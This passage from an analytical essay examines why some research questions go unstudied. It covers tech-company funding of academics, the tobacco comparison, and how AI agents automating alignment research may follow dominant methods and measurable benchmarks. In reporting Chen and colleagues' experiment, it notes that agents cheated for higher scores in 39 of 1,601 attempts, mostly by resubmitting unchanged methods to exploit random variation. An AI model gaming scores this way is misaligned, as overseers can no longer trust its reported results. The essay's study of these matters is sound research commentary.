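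Even the companies' own research reveals little about some uses. Anthropic's Clio tool studies conversations while protecting privacy, but Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not the customers of businesses that build products on its models. Those businesses are responsible for adding safeguards to their products, but in early 2025 there was almost no published research on how many did so or how well the safeguards worked.

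Strauss and colleagues propose three levels of access to companies' data. Approved academics would get limited samples of usage data with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies fear that their records would help people sue them, so the proposal includes some legal protection for sharing data, similar to what American banks have when they report suspicious transactions.

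This would let researchers answer many more questions, but conversation records still don't show what happened to the user afterwards. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot's medical advice hurt anyone would also need to follow up with the patients.

### The comparison with tobacco

Technology companies also fund academics, and some critics have compared these companies with the tobacco industry as a result. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. For 149 of them, they could determine whether the professor had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies, and 77 (52 per cent) had. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 per cent) had. When doctoral funding and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers for whom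 this information was available had some financial tie.

If none of the professors with unknown funding had received company grants, the 52 per cent would fall to 29 and the 58 per cent to 39. Among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company grants, which is also 58 per cent. These figures are therefore no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers. Companies seem to have funded people who worked on AI, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

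The study does not compare what professors worked on before and after receiving the money, so it shows that companies had an opportunity to influence research, but not that the research changed. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intend to influence academia. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced those companies to release their documents, but nothing similar had happened to the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla think the money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

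New Statesman (2021) reported that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage they do is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They chose tobacco partly because readers already find its funding of science repugnant, and they hoped this would make computer scientists look more critically at their own funding. That repugnance may help persuade readers, but it isn't evidence about technology companies.

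They also compare the tobacco industry's research committee with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now left the partnership, saying it had not seen it change its corporate members' attitudes. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing large companies takes time (VentureBeat's *What big tech and big tobacco research funding have in common*). Both statements could be true, and neither shows why the companies founded the partnership.

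There is some direct evidence of intent, all of it about Google. Leaked documents show that the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on certain topics. Another leaked document described a plan to use "academic allies" against European competition rules. Klinger and colleagues also describe how Google opposed publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. They say the dispute ended in the dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the company's leading ethics researchers.

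These episodes suggest that Google tried to control how its staff presented their findings and to use academics in a political dispute. They don't show that Google or any other company paid for research on one subject to draw attention away from another, as the tobacco industry did when it funded work on heredity and stress. The counts of neglected topics don't show this either, because a lack of data or a preference for easily measured problems could produce the same pattern.

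Google has itself treated funding as a reason for suspicion. When the Campaign for Accountability published criticism of the company, Google questioned it because Oracle, a business rival, was one of the group's funders.

### The developers' case

Developers could defend their priorities by pointing to their expertise, but expertise is a poor explanation for neglecting what happens after release. It makes sense for companies to lead research on alignment, because only the company that trains a large model can change its training and see what happens. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, other researchers cited company papers 78 times on average and university papers 22 times. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, at 16 per cent compared with 12 per cent for universities. But companies also have much better data than anyone else on what happens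 after release.

Urgency is a stronger argument. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to create deep learning, has said that bias and discrimination would be a less serious threat than machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings. If he is right, research on loss of control deserves a large share of attention even though discrimination is already hurting people. Silva objects that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. The objection has some force, because a person who loses a job or a home through a biased system may take little comfort in humanity's survival, but it does not show that Hinton ranked the risks wrongly. Hinton's argument also does not determine how to divide the remaining effort, and research on addiction would take few specialists away from alignment.

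Companies have good reasons to limit who sees raw records of conversations with their models. A detailed record of how somebody persuaded a model to help with a cyberattack could teach others to do it, and users don't expect strangers to read their conversations. These reasons don't apply to most summary figures, such as how many teenagers talk to a chatbot for more than three hours a day.

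## What automated prioritization could leave unstudied

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to do research, including research on AI safety. *Automated prioritization* means using AI systems to propose, rank or select the research questions as well. People still seem to make most of these choices, so there is little direct evidence about what automated prioritization would leave out. There is much more evidence about what happens when scientists use AI in other parts of their work.

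### What AI systems decide in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In September the company announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

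OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because the company counted tokens (fragments of words), and choosing a question takes far fewer of them than writing the code to study it. If a researcher asks an agent which of five experiments to run first and follows its one-line answer, the agent has made the decision, but the count would barely reflect it. Agents did still need a lot of guidance, with people intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. All these figures are the company's own, and it calls its measurements preliminary.

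Agents have more freedom once someone has set the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in smaller models. (Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.) The three chose ten faults that were already widely studied and that a released model might plausibly have, including deception, social bias, power-seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

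For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and the results so far, ranked a few methods and wrote a short paper about its first choice. It then trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, all five agents saw the score, and the cycle repeated. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

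The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method had closed. It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 20 per cent. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent could not win by improving only the easiest one.

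For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. For seven of the faults, the team also collected ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

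Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their scores. That suggests they can choose methods without much guidance, but people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), sketches a later stage in which agents would propose new lines of research and new measures of success. People would then act more like a funding body that reads the results of its grants. This is an argument about the future rather than a measured result.

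### AI use and the range of topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked at 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

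To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. They were also more tightly bunched around particular problems.

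The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, and doesn't mean that 4.63 per cent of topics have disappeared. AI papers were less than 1 per cent of the total, so science as a whole could still be covering as many topics as before. Any tool also suits some subjects better than others. Papers that use telescopes presumably cover a smaller part of physics than papers that don't, but that wouldn't show that telescopes had narrowed physics.

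*When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly answers this objection. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of papers was 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among other papers. Papers that used other methods were about as varied in topic as papers that reported no method, so using a method is not in itself associated with a narrow range of topics. But "other methods" combines many tools, each of which might look narrow in topic by itself, so it would be fairer to compare AI with one tool at a time.

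Measurements of whole fields show less change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* compared pairs of papers within each year from 2015 to 2025, using 2.5 million full texts. In physics and mathematics, papers differed from one another about as much in 2025 as in 2015. In computer science they became more alike, but this trend began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a larger effect in medicine, where language models at first widened the range of research and later narrowed it. The centre of the field also moved, plausibly towards topics with plenty of data.

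Most likely, AI papers cover a narrower range of topics but are still too few to change most fields. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data concern older kinds of machine learning, and their method misses AI use that scientists do not mention.

Papers that use AI can cover a narrow range of topics as a group even if each one is original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that such papers tend to be more novel and to receive more citations, although this depends on how the researchers use AI. But a paper is novel if it differs from earlier papers, even if it overlaps in topic with other new ones. If fifty laboratories use AI to study the same newly discovered protein, every paper may be novel even though all fifty share one narrow topic.

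### Learning from a lopsided literature

A system that learns from published research what is worth studying will learn from an incomplete record. In genetics, for example, most papers still concern genes that scientists began studying early. A system that ranked genes by how much people had written about them would recommend more research on those same genes.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. For two of the faults, however, the agents switched from one kind of training to another once it performed better.

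The agents also benefited from following the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the score for sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran each version only once. The popular methods may simply have been good ones. The experiment is fair evidence that agents inherit researchers' habits in choosing methods, but it cannot show that they would also inherit gaps in the questions researchers ask, because the agents did not choose any questions.

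That further step is conjecture, but it is worth taking seriously because an agent might get no sign that it had overlooked a question. It could give up a popular method after seeing another score better, but if it never proposed studying short peaks of benzene, it would get no result that revealed the omission.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI in science, because such bias can lead whole communities of researchers to miss promising directions. The agents' tendency to use the dominant methods makes this freedom doubtful. Jeannot also warns that a flawed result can enter the training data of the next generation of systems and influence the hypotheses they propose. A gap could persist in a similar way, because if systems rarely propose a question, their papers will add little about it to the literature used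 to train their successors.

### Questions without a quick score

Chen and colleagues chose well-known faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They say that without a benchmark, their agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". A fault may lack a benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

The length of an experiment also matters. With half-hour training runs, five agents could test about 150 methods in two days. A study of emotional dependence on a chatbot might need a month, and at that rate five agents, each running one study at a time, would finish 60 in a year. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with faults that appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and they worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

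Measuring only part of a problem can leave the rest uncorrected. When the agents worked with a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues found that agents also cheated for higher scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is usually fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard to check because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. They put steering a body of research in the second group because it requires judging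 which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. An agent trained on people's approval would learn to propose agendas that people like, including agendas with gaps that people tend not to notice.

Across science more widely, researchers also seem to use AI more on measurable questions. Hao and colleagues looked at why scientists used AI on some topics more than others. The amount of available data seemed to matter a lot, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders made almost no difference. They worry that this moves science away from questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

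In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett described a related risk, that scientists who rely on AI may develop "illusions of understanding". For example, they may believe they are exploring every hypothesis they could test when they are exploring only those that AI tools can help them test. Messeri and Crockett did not measure how often this happens, but if they are right, people would be less likely to notice the gaps that AI leaves.

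A preference for measurable problems is the best supported of the possible causes of gaps in automated research, because agents depend on scores to do their work and the pull towards data appears across millions of papers. People also prefer problems they can measure, as the shortage of AI research on addiction and deskilling suggests. Automation would probably strengthen that preference by making measurable research relatively cheaper. If agents cut its cost to a tenth and left the cost of other research unchanged, a funder who wanted the most results for her money would have a new reason to choose it.

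### Many researchers, one model

Scientists who work separately may think of different questions. Suppose ten scientists each have an independent 30 per cent chance of thinking of a particular question. The probability that they all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If all ten instead ask the same AI model and receive the same list, which also has a 30 per cent chance of including the question, the probability that they all miss it is 70 per cent, because nine of the ten lists are duplicates.

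Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about safety research. They say that agents with the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), training process and data will tend to make related mistakes. Ten papers might each present evidence that a new system is safe, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are little better than one. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers also share biases, so replacing the agents with people would not make the evidence fully independent.

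Real models would not give everyone an identical list, since their answers vary by chance and with the wording of the request. How similar the lists are would have to be measured. Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' methods into families and tracked how evenly the methods were spread among them. Variety stayed roughly level during a run, declining slightly, while scores kept rising. More varied exploration was not associated with better scores, so a company interested only in the score would have little reason to pay for variety.

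These results do not isolate the effect of a shared model. The five agents working on each fault used the same model, but they also read the same survey and one another's results, and people who did that might converge too. A better test would give different models and different groups of people the same open request for research questions, without letting any of them see the others' answers. The argument from shared models is sound within limits, but this experiment is only weak evidence of how large the effect is.

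### When output attracts resources

Suppose two topics start with 60 and 40 per cent of the research effort, and in each new round a system divides the effort in proportion to the *square* of each topic's previous share. This is a toy model of a system that gives extra weight to topics with many recent results. The first topic gets 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent of the effort, in the first round, 84 per cent in the second and 96 per cent in the third. The second topic is left with 4 per cent, although no one has judged it unimportant.

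The outcome depends on the rule. If the system divided effort in proportion to the shares rather than to their squares, the topics would stay at 60 and 40 per cent. If it used square roots, they would move towards equality. The toy rule shows only that feedback can turn a modest difference into a very large one when success brings more than proportional rewards.

The use of AI shows signs of such rewards. Citations are more concentrated among AI papers than among others. Hao and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper receives them all. It was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were following a few famous results with little contact among themselves.

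However, citations can be concentrated without resources becoming more concentrated. Hao and colleagues found that funders' priorities hardly affected where scientists used AI, which is some evidence against a feedback loop that runs through funding. Computer science has also converged more slowly since 2021, which does not look like an accelerating process. The idea that feedback is already happening is mostly conjecture.

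Jeannot describes a slower kind of feedback, through buildings and machines. His example is the Genesis Mission, an American programme announced in late 2025 that connects supercomputers and AI systems across the Department of Energy's laboratories. It aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Its subjects include energy, materials, biotechnology and nuclear security, but not climate science. Jeannot attributes this omission to the administration's hostility to climate research. He argues that once most science depends on such systems, questions outside their agenda become harder to ask, because work on them is slower, less visible and harder to fund.

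Jeannot's essay offers no data on whether this has happened. People, not AI, decided to leave out climate science, and their decision was political. His example is more useful as a warning that expensive automation could keep such a decision in effect long after the people who made it have left office.

### What cheap research could make possible

Questions often go unstudied because of cost, and AI could remove that obstacle in many cases. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, the same as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time, not counting the computers that train the small models. A patients' association that could never afford a research team might be able to afford this.

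OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues more generally that more capable models expand what customers can afford to do. Its examples are a business that repairs an inefficient process and one that enters a new market. OpenAI sells these models, and the customers it describes already have money and a use for the results. Hess's explanation of undone science begins with groups that lack both money and a funder interested in their questions.

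AI makes some studies possible that once required too much labour. The comparison of medical research with the burden of disease, for example, depended on a language model that sorted more papers than any team of doctors could have read. Several of the counts of neglected topics in AI research also relied on language models. These studies are good evidence that AI can help people measure gaps, but people chose which topics to count and which baselines to use.

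How much AI would help with undoable science depends on what makes it undoable. If AI made assessment 37 times faster, roughly the ratio of the two hourly rates, the 500 years in the chlorinated chemicals example would shrink to between 13 and 14, which is slow but imaginable. Testing every pair would still take more than 300,000 years. Even the first estimate is probably too optimistic. An agent can design a study and analyse the results in an afternoon, but much of toxicology consists of feeding chemicals to animals and waiting to see whether effects such as tumours develop, which AI would not speed up.

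Missing data are a similar obstacle. Making analysis easier cannot supply air samples that nobody took in Louisiana or conversations that a chatbot company keeps private. Hao and colleagues therefore want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data from places they could not reach before, as well as systems that analyse existing data.

Whether cheaper research goes to neglected questions also depends on who controls the savings. An episode at OpenAI shows how easily resources stay within existing work. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. OpenAI used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity for other models, so total use in the kind of training it analysed hardly changed. The company had good reasons to keep expensive machines busy, and one week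 of substitution proves little about research agendas. But the capacity went to projects that were ready to use it, and neglected questions usually have no such projects.

The narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured could reverse as AI improves, if two economic models by Joshua Gans are right. In these models, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes, AI fills in knowledge between points that scientists have already established. When AI is only moderately good at this, it makes work in familiar areas cheaper and scientists do more of it. Once it is good enough, they turn to more novel research. The models do not predict when that would happen, and novel research is not necessarily what any neglected group wants. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also mentions evidence from particular research settings that AI can direct attention towards less-explored areas, so the effect may already vary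 between fields.

### Searching for gaps

An AI system could look for neglected questions by comparing what patients ask with what trials measure, or by listing genes that large experiments implicate but nobody has followed up. It would be hard, though, to know whether its suggestions were good.

Chen and colleagues propose testing whether a forecaster can predict faults in AI models. Researchers would train it on what people knew about one generation of models and ask it to predict the faults of the next. They could check the predictions because that next generation already exists. A forecaster that did well on past generations could suggest which future faults need a benchmark. Chen and colleagues offer this as future work and report no results.

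The same design would work less well for other sciences. Suppose a system read only the genetics papers published before 2000 and named 20 little-studied genes as promising. If six later turned out to be important and scientists never studied the other 14, the system would appear to be right 30 per cent of the time. But some of the 14 might be important too, and those are the gaps the system is supposed to find. A fair test would require funding research on the genes the system chose and on similar genes chosen at random, then comparing the results.

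Chen and colleagues did test two ways of making the agents' *methods* more varied. In one, agents could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. This raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. The methods did as well as before or better on the benchmarks. In a separate audit that used simulated conversations, the novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. In the other test, each of five agents started from a different human idea, which did not improve the scores. A novelty requirement can therefore push agents away from their usual methods, at least by an AI judge's standards, but variety does not reliably improve results on the measures that the agents are optimizing.

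### Protecting neglected questions

Funders could instead protect neglected questions by reserving part of the budget. In the toy example, suppose a fifth of the effort in each round is divided equally between the two topics and the rest follows the squared rule. The larger topic then reaches 80 per cent after three rounds instead of 96, and eventually settles at about 89 per cent. The reserve keeps the smaller topic from disappearing but leaves it with little more than its guaranteed 10 per cent. The reserve would have to be at least half of the budget to bring the two topics back to equality. Real funding doesn't follow this rule, but a small reserve may do little to protect neglected questions wherever the rest of the system strongly rewards past success.

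A lottery among sound proposals, which Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggested as a protection against industrial selection, would remove the extra reward for success. If 60 per cent of the proposals concerned the first topic, it would receive about 60 per cent of the grants. The lottery would stop the imbalance from growing but would not correct it, and a question that nobody proposed could not win. When AI systems write the proposals, a lottery could also favour the topics for which proposals are easiest to produce in large numbers, unless the funder limited how many each applicant could submit.

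Publishing the questions that a system considered and rejected may be the easiest remedy to adopt. The scientists whom Kempner interviewed had dropped contentious studies privately and left no record, but agents can record their choices in detail. Those in Chen and colleagues' experiment ranked several methods before each attempt, wrote down their choice before seeing any result, and kept a file of what they had tried. A company could publish a similar record of research questions, with the reason for each rejection, with little extra work. Patients, residents or rival scientists could then challenge particular decisions, though they would still have to notice for themselves any question that the system had never considered.
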